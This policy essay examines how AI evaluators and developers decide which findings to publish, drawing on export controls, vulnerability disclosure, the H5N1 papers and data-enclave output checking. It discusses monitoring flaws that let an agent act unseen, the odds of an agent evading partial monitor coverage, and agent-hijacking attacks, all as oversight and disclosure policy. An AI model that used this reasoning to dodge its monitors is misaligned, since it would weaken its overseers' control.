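The design document has the same status under both clauses because the exclusion covers the results of research, not its inputs. The University of Akron's *Fundamental Research* warns that controlled information received for the research remains export controlled even when the results are not. If the document contains controlled technology, the developer may need a licence before showing it to the German researcher. The developer therefore has a legitimate reason to ask about nationality, even though a citizenship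 limit on the team could end the exclusion. The group may be able to avoid this conflict by working without the document or by moving the part that needs it into a separate project.

According to Akron, the exclusion also does not cover physical equipment or software with access limitations. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* adds research conducted outside the United States, collaborations with parties on government prohibited lists, and dealings with embargoed countries. If an evaluator has an office in London, the exclusion therefore may not cover the people there.

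### Where controls on model weights stand

A model's weights are the most sensitive input an evaluator could receive. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this rule. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026), so it still applied to anyone holding covered weights.

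An interim rule ended this on 19 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it formally rescinds the January 2025 rule and removes the control on weights, but tightens controls on advanced chips and on remote access to them. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Unpublished weights are still subject to the EAR, which also cover items that their control list doesn't name. Such items usually need a licence only for particular destinations, users or uses.

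The government can also impose a control on a single company without writing a general rule. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a company that it needs a licence for specified exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter covered the Mythos and Fable models and any foreign person worldwide, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic switched off the affected models for all customers in response. According to Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said the government was concerned about a possible way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, a problem the company described as narrow. The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

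Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to extend export controls to AI models and access to them. Foreign evaluators had little reason to expect this. BIS had previously advised that merely providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider sends the user no technology or software (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). A similar letter in the middle of an evaluation could suddenly remove half the team. Before starting, an evaluator should ask whether any such letter covers the model and agree on what happens to unfinished findings if one arrives.

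### The argument over the 1985 line

Under the directive, the government either classifies research or leaves it open. This division may be outdated, partly because the directive was written when universities did the open science and companies did the secret development. In AI, the same finding can belong to both kinds of work. A paper on how to bypass a model's safeguards explains why models fail and also helps people make them fail. Its details may be dangerous without being state secrets, and if a foundation paid for the work, the directive doesn't apply. The directive's drafters foresaw part of this, warning that as government, universities and industry worked more closely together, "a more significant problem may well develop".

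Defenders value the line between classified and unclassified research because it lets researchers know before they begin whether their results can be restricted. Classification has formal procedures, while a looser category of "sensitive" research would let officials hold back results without following them, even when the results are merely embarrassing. The US government has reaffirmed the policy since the Cold War. UIDP's *Contract Accord 7*, a guide to contracts between universities and companies, cites a May 2010 Defense Department memorandum meant to keep the department from restricting the results of unclassified fundamental research.

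Some early critics thought the directive protected too little. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* from the period, argued that the text contained a loophole. The directive allows restrictions under "applicable U.S. Statutes", and export controls rest on a statute, so its protection was never as firm as its admirers suggest.

For AI evaluations, the defenders have the better case. The critics are right that some unclassified findings are dangerous, but those are usually specific details, such as a working exploit. An evaluator can withhold them without giving anyone the power to approve the rest of its results. The government can also act without a new category of restricted research, as it did when it used a single letter to cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models.

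## Telling dangerous detail from embarrassing results

Some of an evaluator's findings could help an attacker, some could help a competitor, and some would only make the developer look bad. A developer that wants to hold back an embarrassing result can usually call it a security risk or a trade secret, and sometimes the claim will be true. The contract should therefore include a test that the developer and evaluator can apply to one item at a time.

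### Four questions about security

Whoever wants to withhold an item on security grounds should be able to answer these questions:

- Who could do what harm with it? A usable answer names a kind of person and an action, such as a criminal breaking into servers that run a particular program. "It could be misused" is too vague to check.
- Could that person get it elsewhere? An attack technique from a textbook is no more dangerous in an evaluation report.
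- Would a less detailed version support the same conclusion? If so, the evaluator can publish that version and keep the rest back.
- When does the danger end? The answer should be a date or an event, such as the release of a patch.

If nobody can say who would use an item to do what harm, there is no security reason to withhold it. For example, the sentence "the developer's risk claim is unsupported" does not help an attacker. The developer may lose customers over it, which is a real harm, and an unfair one if the evaluator has made a mistake. But the way to fix a mistake is to let the developer point it out before publication. If the sentence is correct, customers have good reason to react to it.

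### Five levels of detail

It is easier to find a less detailed version if both sides use the same scale. A finding about hacking could appear at any of five levels:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | The model can break into a simulated company network without human help |
| Magnitude | It solved 31 of 100 hacking tasks |
| Method | It usually got in with passwords that staff had left in shared files |
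| Single instance | A transcript of one successful attack |
| Step-by-step recipe | Code or commands that someone else could run |

Details lower in the table are usually more dangerous to release. Most readers need only the conclusion and the magnitude, but other researchers need the method to check the work. The evaluator should therefore remove details from the bottom of the table upward, and stop as soon as the remaining text no longer enables the harm.

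The scale has exceptions. A bare number can be dangerous if an intruder can use it to estimate his chance of being caught. Even a conclusion can be dangerous if it alerts people to something they hadn't thought of trying, which biosecurity specialists call an attention hazard. That risk is a weak reason to stay silent about a commercial AI model's hacking ability, because people will try to hack with the model whether or not an evaluator says it is good at it.

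### A separate test for trade secrets

The security questions give the wrong answer for some items. No criminal can do anything with a figure for training compute, but the developer may have a fair reason to keep it from competitors. For a trade secret, the questions should be:

- Did the developer supply the information, and has it kept it secret so far?
- What would a competitor do differently after reading it?
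- Would a range or a comparison support the same conclusion?
- When will it stop being commercially useful?

Reviewers can separate trade secrets from reputational concerns by asking whether a competitor would build its product differently after seeing the information. If so, the information is a trade secret. If the only effect would be that customers buy less, the developer is protecting its reputation. This is a working test for negotiations, and a lawyer would have to supply the legal definition.

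Protecting a trade secret should also be a weaker reason to withhold information than preventing a security risk, because a leaked secret mostly harms the developer, while a leaked exploit may harm strangers. If a developer claims that its model is too small to be dangerous, for example, the compute figure is the main evidence for a public safety claim, and the developer should have to accept publication of at least a range.

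### The US government's rule against hiding embarrassment

Government officials might also use secrecy to hide mistakes. *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which President Obama signed that December, sets the US rules for classifying national security information. Section 1.7 prohibits classifying information, or keeping it classified, in order to "conceal violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error". It also prohibits doing so to prevent embarrassment to a person, organization or agency, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that doesn't need protection. President Reagan's order of April 1982 had nearly the same wording.

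Other parts of the 2009 order address many of the same issues as the four security questions. The official who classifies something must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do, and must set a date or event that ends the secrecy. Officials shouldn't classify something if there is significant doubt about the need to. When only a small part of a document is secret, they should put that part in a separate addendum, where practicable, so that the rest can circulate. Officials may also classify a collection of harmless facts if together they reveal something that meets the standard for secrecy and that no single fact reveals.

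An evaluation contract could borrow most of this. Apollo's terms with OpenAI already rule out redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and a contract could also bar the developer from using redaction to hide a mistake or a breach of the law or its own safety policy. The ban on restraining competition is harder to copy, because trade secrets exist to protect an advantage over competitors.

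The rule is hard to enforce because it concerns the official's purpose, which nobody else can see. An official who wants to hide a report on a failed security system can use a reason the order already provides, since it lets officials classify "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems" relating to national security, and the report probably describes some. Someone has to read the report to judge whether that reason is genuine, and most of the people allowed to read it work for or depend on the government.

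The order lets authorised holders of information challenge its classification without retribution, before an impartial official or panel, and then appeal to an interagency panel. But this right doesn't cover documents that an author must submit for prepublication review, and the rule about significant doubt creates no rights that a court can enforce. Outsiders can use the Freedom of Information Act. Its exemption for classified material, quoted in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*, protects only material that is "in fact properly classified", so a requester can dispute the classification, but has to do so without having seen the document. Congress evidently thought that officials were still classifying too much. It passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act, which Obama signed in October 2010, less than a year after he signed the order, according to the Congressional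 Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*.

The public can't file a freedom of information request with a private AI company. But the evaluator has seen the material, so it can judge better than a journalist whether a redaction protects a secret or just hides a failure. A contractual ban on hiding embarrassing results is useful only if the evaluator may publicly say when a redaction does so, as METR may at Anthropic, or can take the dispute to someone independent.

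### The H5N1 papers

In 2011, a US government panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, reviewed two papers on H5N1 bird flu and tried to have their dangerous results published without the methods. The virus rarely infected people but killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin had each altered it to spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

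The board could only make recommendations because, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes, it had no legal authority to control publication. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the official statements. On 20 December 2011, the government announced that the board wanted the general conclusions published, but without the methods and other details that could let someone repeat the experiments. Board members explained in January that their recommendation was unanimous and unprecedented in the life sciences. The board thought the world needed to know that the virus could evolve this way in order to prepare, but didn't think this required publishing instructions for making such a virus.

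At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 nations signed a call for full publication. The researchers presented more data and revised their papers. On 29 and 30 March, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity reviewed the new versions and voted again. According to its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), members unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's, after some scientific clarifications.

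The majority thought the revised papers were not "immediately enabling", because the mutations described didn't appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also thought the data could help countries watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding it could damage international cooperation on pandemics. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would enable misuse in the near term, since his altered viruses seemed as pathogenic as the original strain. They doubted that health agencies could soon make much use of the mutation data.

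Practical difficulties also played a part. Ken Berns, a board member, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that the board "couldn't make redaction work". There was no good international mechanism for passing the withheld details to the people who needed them, and no agency was willing to take on the job. The board's own findings called for such a mechanism. Kawaoka gave a different explanation in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, saying he believed the board had come to better understand the work's public-health value. *Nature* published his paper online on 2 May.

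The board changed its recommendation after seeing revised papers and new data, so the second vote doesn't prove that the first was wrong. The two sides of the board disagreed about who could do what harm with the details, and how soon, which is what a security review should be about. Neither side wanted to hide the conclusion. Berns's account also matters for AI evaluators, because withholding a detail from everyone also withholds it from the people who could fix the problem. AI evaluators should find it easier to share details with only those people, because the details of a flaw in one company's monitoring may need to reach only that company, a government institute and a few other developers, whereas the flu data could have been useful to health officials in many countries.

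### Secrecy with a deadline

Software researchers handle dangerous findings through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker first and withholds the technical details while the maker prepares a fix.

Whether and how quickly a software flaw gets fixed depends heavily on who sets the publication date. Researchers at Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, previously let the maker decide for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. The team now gives makers 90 days to release a fix. If the fix comes out in time, the team publishes the details 30 days later. Otherwise it publishes at the deadline, with up to 14 days' grace if a fix is imminent. The deadline is seven days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. If a maker says it won't fix a flaw, the team publishes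 the details, since the maker can't easily claim that the flaw is both harmless and too dangerous to discuss.

By late July 2025, Project Zero had given 2,131 flaws a deadline and had published details of only 95 of them before users could get a patch. The contrast with the earlier period suggests that the deadline helped, though other things may have improved over the same years.

Publishing an unpatched flaw could endanger users. Project Zero responds that it typically describes only one part of an attack, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have managed without its help. The team is defending its own policy, and its argument depends on attacks being hard to build. AI may make them much easier. A model that can write item (d), the working exploit in the invented package, could perhaps also turn a published description into an attack. That is a reason to publish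 less detail at the deadline, but not to drop the deadline.

The public can also learn that a flaw exists long before it learns the details. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero waits about a week after reporting a flaw and then announces that it has reported one. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page lists the maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. An attacker learns very little from this list, because all complex software has flaws. An AI evaluator could do the same by announcing that it reported a serious monitoring flaw on 3 March and that the developer has until 1 June to fix it.

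Developers don't always allow this. In one version of its rules, Anthropic asks outsiders who find flaws in its products not to disclose even that a flaw exists until the company confirms in writing that they may. Anthropic is more open about flaws that its own models find in other people's software. By 2 November 2026, it had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects and knew of 629 that they had patched. It publishes these totals even though most of the flaws may still be unpatched. For each finding, it first publishes only a date and a hash, which is a string of characters computed from the full details. Nobody can work out the details from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can check that they match. Anthropic adds the severity after it has sent its report, and the project's name when the disclosure window closes.

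Someone also has to check that deadlines are met. About three weeks after Anthropic launched this public list, the security firm VulnCheck counted ten findings that Anthropic had not disclosed within the 90-day limit.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI evaluation centre, followed a similar sequence in 2025 when it tested ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's agent for operating websites and other software on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new security flaws. Under certain circumstances, an attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the agent could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The public account,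 which appeared in September, gives the conclusion, the success rate and the general type of attack, but no instructions for carrying it out.

That account came from OpenAI. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) referred readers to the companies' blog posts for the findings, and so did the UK's AI Security Institute. This does little harm when the developer has fixed everything in a day and the events reflect well on it, but it would work poorly for a flaw that the developer had ignored for six months.

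### Hazardous detail in chemical and biological tests

Disclosure deadlines work for software flaws because a patch makes the details mostly harmless. Nobody can patch human biology, so instructions for making a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades. Evaluators of chemical and biological capabilities need a way to withhold some details indefinitely while still letting readers judge the test.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for such tests. Its 28 criteria cover matters such as the number of questions, how the evaluators graded the answers, and which safeguards were active. Developers may leave out information that would reveal proprietary methods or that is hazardous, such as detailed guidance on acquiring weapons or little-known facts about specific pathogens. They lose no marks if they give the missing information to an independent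 party, such as a government AI institute, and say so in the report, and that party provides a statement about what it saw.

The standard also calls for a sample question and answer from each test, and shows how to publish one safely. Its model example blacks out the pathogen, the modification and the laboratory steps, but keeps the structure of the task. It also gives the approximate length of the missing passages and the question's difficulty, which is about average. Readers can tell that the test required long, specialised answers without learning what those answers were.

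STREAM acknowledges its limits. It measures how well a developer reports a test, so a badly designed test can still score highly. Its first version covers only benchmarks (fixed sets of questions), not experiments that measure how much a model helps people in a laboratory. The value of the exemption for withheld details also depends on which independent party reviews them. A government institute with its own biologists can check whether the details support the conclusion, but a review by a consultant whom the developer chose and paid is less convincing.

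### The eight items

Here is how the tests and the five levels apply to the invented release package:

| Item | Level | Possible harm | What to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) 31 of 100 hacking tasks solved | Magnitude | Very little for attackers, who can test the model themselves after launch. Competitors may learn something before then | The score, by launch day at the latest |
| (b) Scores by task category | Magnitude | Could show attackers what the model does best, if a category is very narrow | The table, with narrow categories merged into broader ones |
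| (c) 40 transcripts | Single instances, some with recipes | May contain working attack commands, passwords and details of the developer's systems | A few typical transcripts with the harmful lines removed. All 40 go to a government institute |
| (d) Working exploit for unpatched software | Recipe | Criminals could use it immediately | Now, that the model wrote one. After the patch, a description of the flaw. The code, probably never |
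| (e) Flaw in the developer's monitoring | Method | An intruder or a misbehaving agent could avoid detection | Now, that a serious flaw exists. After the repair, what it was |
| (f) Share of agent activity monitored | Magnitude | Helps someone estimate the chance of going unnoticed | Now, a range. Later, the exact figure |
| (g) Training compute | Magnitude | None for security, but competitors could estimate costs | Nothing, unless a conclusion depends on it. Then a range, attributed to the developer |
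| (h) The risk claim is unsupported | Conclusion | Only to the developer's reputation | The whole sentence, now |

The evaluator should explain how it chose which transcripts to publish, because a developer would prefer those in which the model did nothing alarming. Forty transcripts are probably too few to help a competitor train an imitation, so trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold all of them.

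The exploit affects the maker of the unpatched software, so the evaluator and the developer can't settle the matter between themselves. Somebody has to tell the maker at once. The contract should specify who, because the developer might otherwise keep quiet to avoid explaining how it got the exploit.

### A monitoring flaw before and after repair

Suppose item (e) is a way for an AI agent to run commands that the monitor never records. This is realistic, since METR and Redwood found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring during their summer pilot. Until the flaw is fixed, malicious employees and intruders using stolen accounts could exploit it, and so could the agent itself if it can read about the flaw online. None of them is likely to find a description elsewhere, and knowing about the flaw may be all they need to exploit it. Project Zero's argument for publishing unfixed flaws is therefore weaker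 here.

The evaluator can still publish that it found a way for agents to act unseen, how serious it considers this, when it told the developer, and that the developer's risk claim doesn't hold until someone fixes the flaw. The deadline can often be shorter than 90 days, because the developer only has to change its own system, while a software maker has to get a patch onto millions of machines. Some repairs will take longer, for example if the monitor was never built to cover a whole class of tools. If the deadline passes without a repair, the evaluator should say so publicly and give the details to a government institute or the developer's board, but shouldn't publish instructions for evading the monitor.

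Once the developer has repaired the flaw in its monitor, the usual reason for withholding the description no longer applies. Before publishing it, the evaluator should test whether the repair works and whether it fixes the underlying weakness or just the one example. Google Project Zero reports several cases in which a first patch was incomplete or introduced another flaw. Other developers may have built their monitors the same way, so the evaluator should first tell them about the flaw privately and give them a fixed period to check. After that, the remaining objection to publishing is usually that it would show the developer had a bad monitor, which isn't a reason for secrecy.

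### A coverage figure that is useful and damning

Item (f) is harder because the same finding both helps an attacker and discredits the developer. Suppose the developer claimed that its monitoring would catch an agent misusing its access, and the evaluator finds that the monitoring covers only 60 per cent of agent activity.

How much this helps an attacker depends on where the gaps in monitoring are. If the system picks actions to monitor at random, with a 60 per cent chance each time, an agent that needs one action has a 40 per cent chance of avoiding the monitor, and an agent that needs ten has a chance of about one in 10,000 (0.4 to the power of ten). But if the unmonitored activity belongs to particular teams, an agent working for one of them is never monitored at all. The overall figure is therefore much less dangerous than a breakdown by team or tool, and the evaluator should withhold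 the breakdown for longer.

A range is usually enough for the public. If the developer's claim requires at least 95 per cent coverage, a range of 50 to 75 per cent shows that the claim fails and gives an attacker little to plan with. If the developer objects to a range, the evaluator can publish that coverage was too low to support the claim. The evaluator can publish the exact figure once the developer has closed the gaps, or on a fixed date so that the developer can't delay publication by leaving them open.

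An evaluator can examine the developer's motive by asking whether it would have objected to publishing a figure of 99 per cent. If the developer would have put that number in a press release, its objection to 60 per cent is at least partly about reputation. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because an attacker learns more from a low figure than from a high one. The two sides can avoid the argument by agreeing, before the test, on when and how precisely the evaluator will publish the figure, whatever it turns out to be.

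## Checking results inside the secure environment

After an evaluator and a developer agree on what the evaluator may publish, someone still has to inspect the files before they leave the secure environment. Data enclaves, known in the UK as trusted research environments, have a lot of practice at this. They are secure facilities where approved researchers analyse medical, tax or census records without taking copies away. Most enclaves check every table and chart before releasing it, because even honest researchers make mistakes. Enclave staff also have to deal with data suppliers who dislike the results.

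### The last of five protections

Enclaves commonly plan their security with a framework called the Five Safes. Ritchie (2023), in *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking*, sets out what it covers:

- Projects: why is someone doing this research, and for whom?
- People: will the researchers look after the data, and do they need training?
- Settings: how well does the room or computer system prevent misuse?
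- Data: is the data more detailed than the project needs?
- Outputs: could the published results still reveal something about a person or firm?

The output check deals only with the last of the five questions. The *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation when Checking the Disclosure Risk* (2023), from SACRO, a UK project on semi-automatic checking of research outputs, rates outputs as the lowest risk of the five. By the time a result reaches the checker, the enclave has approved the project, trained the researcher and replaced names in the data with codes, so the checker is looking for accidental disclosures. Ritchie doesn't expect checkers to catch a researcher who falsifies results to smuggle data out, partly because they probably couldn't.

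Similarly, an AI developer has less need for a strict output check if it has screened the evaluators, given them locked-down devices and limited what they can open.

### From request to record

Green, Kendal and colleagues (2024), in *Setting up output checking processes*, explain how enclaves run the check, drawing partly on a retreat with 20 practitioners from 15 organisations. A typical request goes like this:

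1. **Request.** The researcher chooses the results she needs, puts them where the checkers can find them and notifies the team. She shouldn't send everything, because research produces many duplicates and false starts.
2. **Description.** She explains what each output shows and supplies the numbers behind it, such as how many people each average covers. Without these, the checker can't assess the output and should send it back.
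3. **Two checks.** One member of staff checks the output, and a second checks it if the first passes it. This saves time compared with having both check everything, but the second checker may trust the first too much.
4. **Query.** If something is unclear, the checker asks the researcher. A quick phone call often works better than a chain of emails.
5. **Decision.** The checker approves the request, approves part of it, or rejects it and explains what to fix.
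6. **Record.** The enclave records every decision, in case the researcher complains or the enclave wants to review its own performance. It doesn't need to record every conversation.

The explanation in step 5 is especially useful against suppression. Ritchie says checkers must always give a reason for a refusal, mainly so that the researcher can amend the output and learn from the mistake. A specific reason also lets her test the refusal. If the checker writes "row 7 covers four people and the minimum is ten" instead of just "too sensitive", she can count the people herself.

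Partial approval also matters, because one row that fails the check needn't delay the rest of a report. However, Green and colleagues leave this decision to the checker, whose job does not include editing other people's files.

### Minimum counts

The simplest test requires each figure to be based on data from a minimum number of people or firms. An average for one person is that person's own value. With two people, each can use the average and their own value to work out the other's. With three, nobody can do this without colluding, so textbooks set the minimum at three. According to Ritchie, most organisations now use five or ten to leave a margin for error. National Records of Scotland has one threshold for ordinary outputs and a higher one for outputs based on more sensitive data.

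When a group is too small, the researcher can merge it with another, round the numbers or remove the figure. Removing one figure often isn't enough. If a table shows 18 men and a total of 22 graduates, anyone can work out that the blank cell for women was 4. The researcher has to remove or adjust the total as well.

### Dominance

A figure can meet the minimum count and still reveal one firm's data. Suppose four firms have turnovers of £90 million, £5 million, £3 million and £2 million, and a researcher wants to publish the total of £100 million. Four firms meet the textbook minimum, but the second-largest firm can subtract its own £5 million from the total and conclude that the largest firm's turnover is at most £95 million. That estimate is less than 6 per cent too high.

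A common test for this adds up the figures for every firm except the two largest and compares this remainder with the largest firm's figure. Under a 10 per cent rule, the remainder has to exceed 10 per cent of £90 million, which is £9 million. Here it is only £5 million, so the total fails the test.

Ritchie thinks dominance rarely matters in practice. The risk arises only if the second-largest firm knows it is second, and large competitors often know more about each other than a published total would tell them. For example, BP and Shell dominate the UK oil industry but probably learn little about each other from its total turnover. Enclave staff told SACRO much the same, and said the problem mostly arises with business data.

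### Differencing

Scores can leak by subtraction, as the tenth team's monitoring coverage did in the earlier example. In enclaves, this is called differencing. In the invented release package, the model solved 31 of 100 hacking tasks. Suppose the evaluator also publishes the score without the tasks that use one vendor's software, which is 28 of 96. Both scores easily meet a minimum count of ten, but subtracting one from the other shows that the model solved three of the four tasks that use the vendor's software. The vendor may have lent its software on the condition that nobody publish results for it.

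The evaluator can avoid this by publishing only one of the two scores, or by leaving out a larger mixed group of tasks. A checker who sees only the second table can't spot the problem, so the site needs a record of earlier releases.

Ritchie advises checkers not to look through earlier releases unless they suspect someone has asked for nearly the same output twice. There is little evidence that differencing causes trouble across separate research projects, because researchers clean and divide the data differently. It is a more realistic problem for official statistics, where the same office publishes many consistent tables from the same records.

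Like official statistics, AI evaluation results can overlap across publications. The developer's system card, the evaluator's report and a government institute's summary may all give scores for the same model on the same tasks. A checker therefore needs to compare a new table with everything already public about that model.

### When the answer is all or none

Checkers also look for results that are true of everyone in a group. If a study reports that nobody in a village earns more than £45,000, readers learn something about every resident, however large the village is. Enclaves call this "class disclosure". Some cases are harmless because the result is obvious, such as a table showing that no patient over 80 has a living parent.

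A strict rule against results that reveal something about every member of a group would block some of the most important findings. Ritchie gives the example of a study finding that no child receiving free school meals has their own computer. This reveals something about each child, but the public may need to know it, so the checker can pass the decision to someone senior.

An AI evaluator could run into the same difficulty. "The monitor caught none of the 20 attacks" is an all-or-none result, and probably the most important line in the report. A developer that copied an enclave's rule about zeros could block it automatically. The rule exists to protect people, and this result is about a monitor. If the result would help an attacker, the developer should use the security questions from the previous section instead.

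### Fixed rules or judgement

Enclaves can apply these tests in two ways. Under rules-based checking, limits apply whatever the circumstances, so if the minimum group size is ten, a group of nine is always too small. The checker needs little training, and everyone gets the same answer. But any fixed limit causes errors, because a low one lets some secrets out and a high one blocks harmless results.

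Under principles-based checking, the same limit is a starting point. A researcher can ask for an exception if the output is harmless, the detail is important to the work, and she rarely makes such requests. The checker can also be stricter than the limit if the data are unusually sensitive. The enclave can set a high minimum without blocking much good research, because researchers can request exceptions for the results that matter to them. But researchers and checkers both need training, and two checkers may reach different decisions on the same output.

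According to *Quantitative Data*, a 2025 practitioners' overview, every major UK secure research environment for social science and public health uses principles-based checking, except in Northern Ireland. Producers of official statistics generally prefer fixed rules. According to Ritchie, the difference is smaller in practice because most research facilities that claim to follow fixed rules quietly make exceptions.

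Ritchie also warns against asking researchers to prove that an output is safe. Nobody can rule out every possible way of identifying someone, so a nervous checker can always raise another possibility. He recommends assuming that the output is safe and then looking for a plausible chain of events that ends in a disclosure.

Ritchie gives the example of a chart of wages by age, in which one 45-year-old earns far more than everyone else. The chart might identify her if all the data came from one company and readers knew that she ran it. The checker can easily find out whether this is the case. She might also have told a friend that she took part in the survey, and the friend might look for her in the chart. Ritchie considers this too unlikely to justify holding the chart back.

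Checking systems built on distrust tend to favour the side that can keep asking questions, which at an AI company is the developer. Principles-based checking, which relies on the checker's discretion, works well at an enclave because the checker usually has no stake in the findings. Discretion is riskier when the checker works for the developer. AI evaluations would do better with fixed rules for routine outputs, such as scores, and a way for the evaluator to request exceptions. The developer could be stricter than the rules only if it described in writing a plausible chain of events leading from release to harm. Its staff also shouldn't decide whether a detail is important enough to publish, although enclave checkers do consider this before spending time on an exception.

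### Workload, delay and error

Most output checks are quick. Ritchie's guide divides requests into three types. About 90 per cent are routine, and a junior checker or a computer can handle them. Another 9 per cent need some judgement, and the remaining 1 per cent involve something new and need an expert.

At its peak, the data laboratory at the UK's Office for National Statistics handled about 2,500 requests a year, or roughly ten each working day. One person checked the day's requests, generally within half an hour. Staff believed they refused about 5 per cent.

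SACRO says that checking a single output should take minutes, but that some facilities take ten days to clear results because they get so many requests. An AI evaluator who waits ten days may not get the results out before the model launches, and a developer that wants to suppress a finding could leave it in the queue.

Green and colleagues recommend basing the promised response time on how long checks actually take. In their example, an enclave clears 85 per cent of requests in a day and another 10 per cent in three days. It should promise a response within three days, and for the difficult 5 per cent, that response should explain any delay. Setting a longer limit as a precaution tends to slow all checks, because staff take the time they have. If an outside organisation also reviews the results, the enclave should record that delay separately so that everyone can see who caused it.

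Error rates are less well known. SACRO urges enclaves to monitor the mistakes of both people and software, but gives no rate for either. Green and colleagues suggest counting the problems that the first checker misses and the second finds. They report good evidence that researchers make mistakes when protecting confidentiality, but little evidence so far of serious harm from a published result. They also warn that checkers may have an incentive to be too cautious, so an AI test site should count its wrongful refusals as well as its leaks.

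### Semi-automatic checking with SACRO

Software can do much of the routine checking. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2024) describes a free tool developed by the SACRO project. A researcher writes her usual command in Python, R or Stata and puts the word "acro" in front of it, and the tool produces the table and tests it at the same time. Because the tests run on the original data, the tool can count the people or firms behind each figure, a number that a checker looking at a finished table often doesn't have.

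The tool shows the researcher which cells fail and why. She can have the tool hide those cells, or she can ask for an exception and give a reason. A human checker then sees the output, the test results and any reason she gave on one screen, and decides whether to release the output.

Each enclave chooses its own settings in a file. With the tool's default settings, the total for the four firms would fail three tests:

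| Test | Default setting | The four firms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum count | At least 10 | 4 | Fail |
| All but the two largest, compared with the largest | At least 10% | 5.6% | Fail |
| Share of the two largest in the total | Below 90% | 95% | Fail |

By default, the tool also treats zeros as disclosive, so a person has to decide whether a striking all-or-none result should go out.

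Preen and colleagues say a pass means that the output has met the minimum that staff would otherwise have checked by hand, not that it is certified as safe. The tool doesn't compare tables with one another, so it would miss the vendor's three out of four. It supports few types of chart. Researchers can submit other files through it, but it only flags them for a person to examine.

UK enclaves have taken it up fairly quickly. Preen and colleagues list the SAIL Databank in Wales and the Scottish National Safe Haven among those deploying it. *Quantitative Data* reports that by 2025 all of the UK's secure social science facilities planned to adopt it.

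A tool like this could also make it harder for developers to suppress unfavorable results. It applies the same tests whether or not the scores are favorable, and the evaluator and developer could agree on its settings before testing starts. If the developer then refused to release a table that had passed, the record would show that a person made that decision, and that person would have to explain it.

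### Checking for disclosure and nothing else

Green and colleagues advise enclave staff to check outputs only for disclosure risk, and not to assess statistical quality unless it affects confidentiality. A checker who notices an error can mention it, but the researcher decides what to publish. There is also anecdotal evidence that researchers take less care when they think enclave staff are proofreading their work.

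Government departments that see a full paper can be sensitive about its results and its comments on their activities. This is one reason to send checkers only the statistics and whatever they need to assess them. Checkers then can't object to the tone of a discussion section they haven't seen, and they have less to read. However, researchers who send only statistics tend to leave out information that the checkers need.

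Some data suppliers insist on seeing the results before release. Green and colleagues suggest asking whether the supplier can block an output or only comment on it, and what it is looking for. If the supplier's concern is confidentiality, the enclave's staff should ask what their own checks are missing. The supplier may know something that the checkers don't, in which case it can train them to look for it. Where possible, the supplier's opinion should be advisory, and it should have a fixed time to respond.

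Like that government department, an AI developer that hosts an embedded assessment supplies the data, and the findings are about its own conduct. But the developer also employs the checkers, so there are no separate enclave staff to ask these questions. It can partly make up for this by assigning the checks to security staff who see the files but not the draft report. They would decide only whether a file reveals protected information and, if it does, point to the line that reveals it.

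Two other grounds for refusing an output could bring reputational concerns back into the decision. One is scope. Many enclaves ask researchers to confirm that an output falls within the approved project, but Green and colleagues doubt that checkers can enforce this. They found only two cases of out-of-scope outputs, and both were obviously about a different subject. At an AI company, managers could easily claim that an unwelcome finding falls outside the assignment, so the output check is a bad place to decide scope.

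The other is the appearance of a leak. Ritchie allows enclaves to consider whether readers might wrongly think they can identify someone, because the resulting complaint could damage trust in the enclave. He imagines a street survey in Cardiff in which only one person who doesn't speak Welsh supports independence, and a reader might say, "That must be X." This is a fair concern about a table of data on people, but a developer shouldn't extend it to any result that would make the company look careless.

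### What works for AI evaluations

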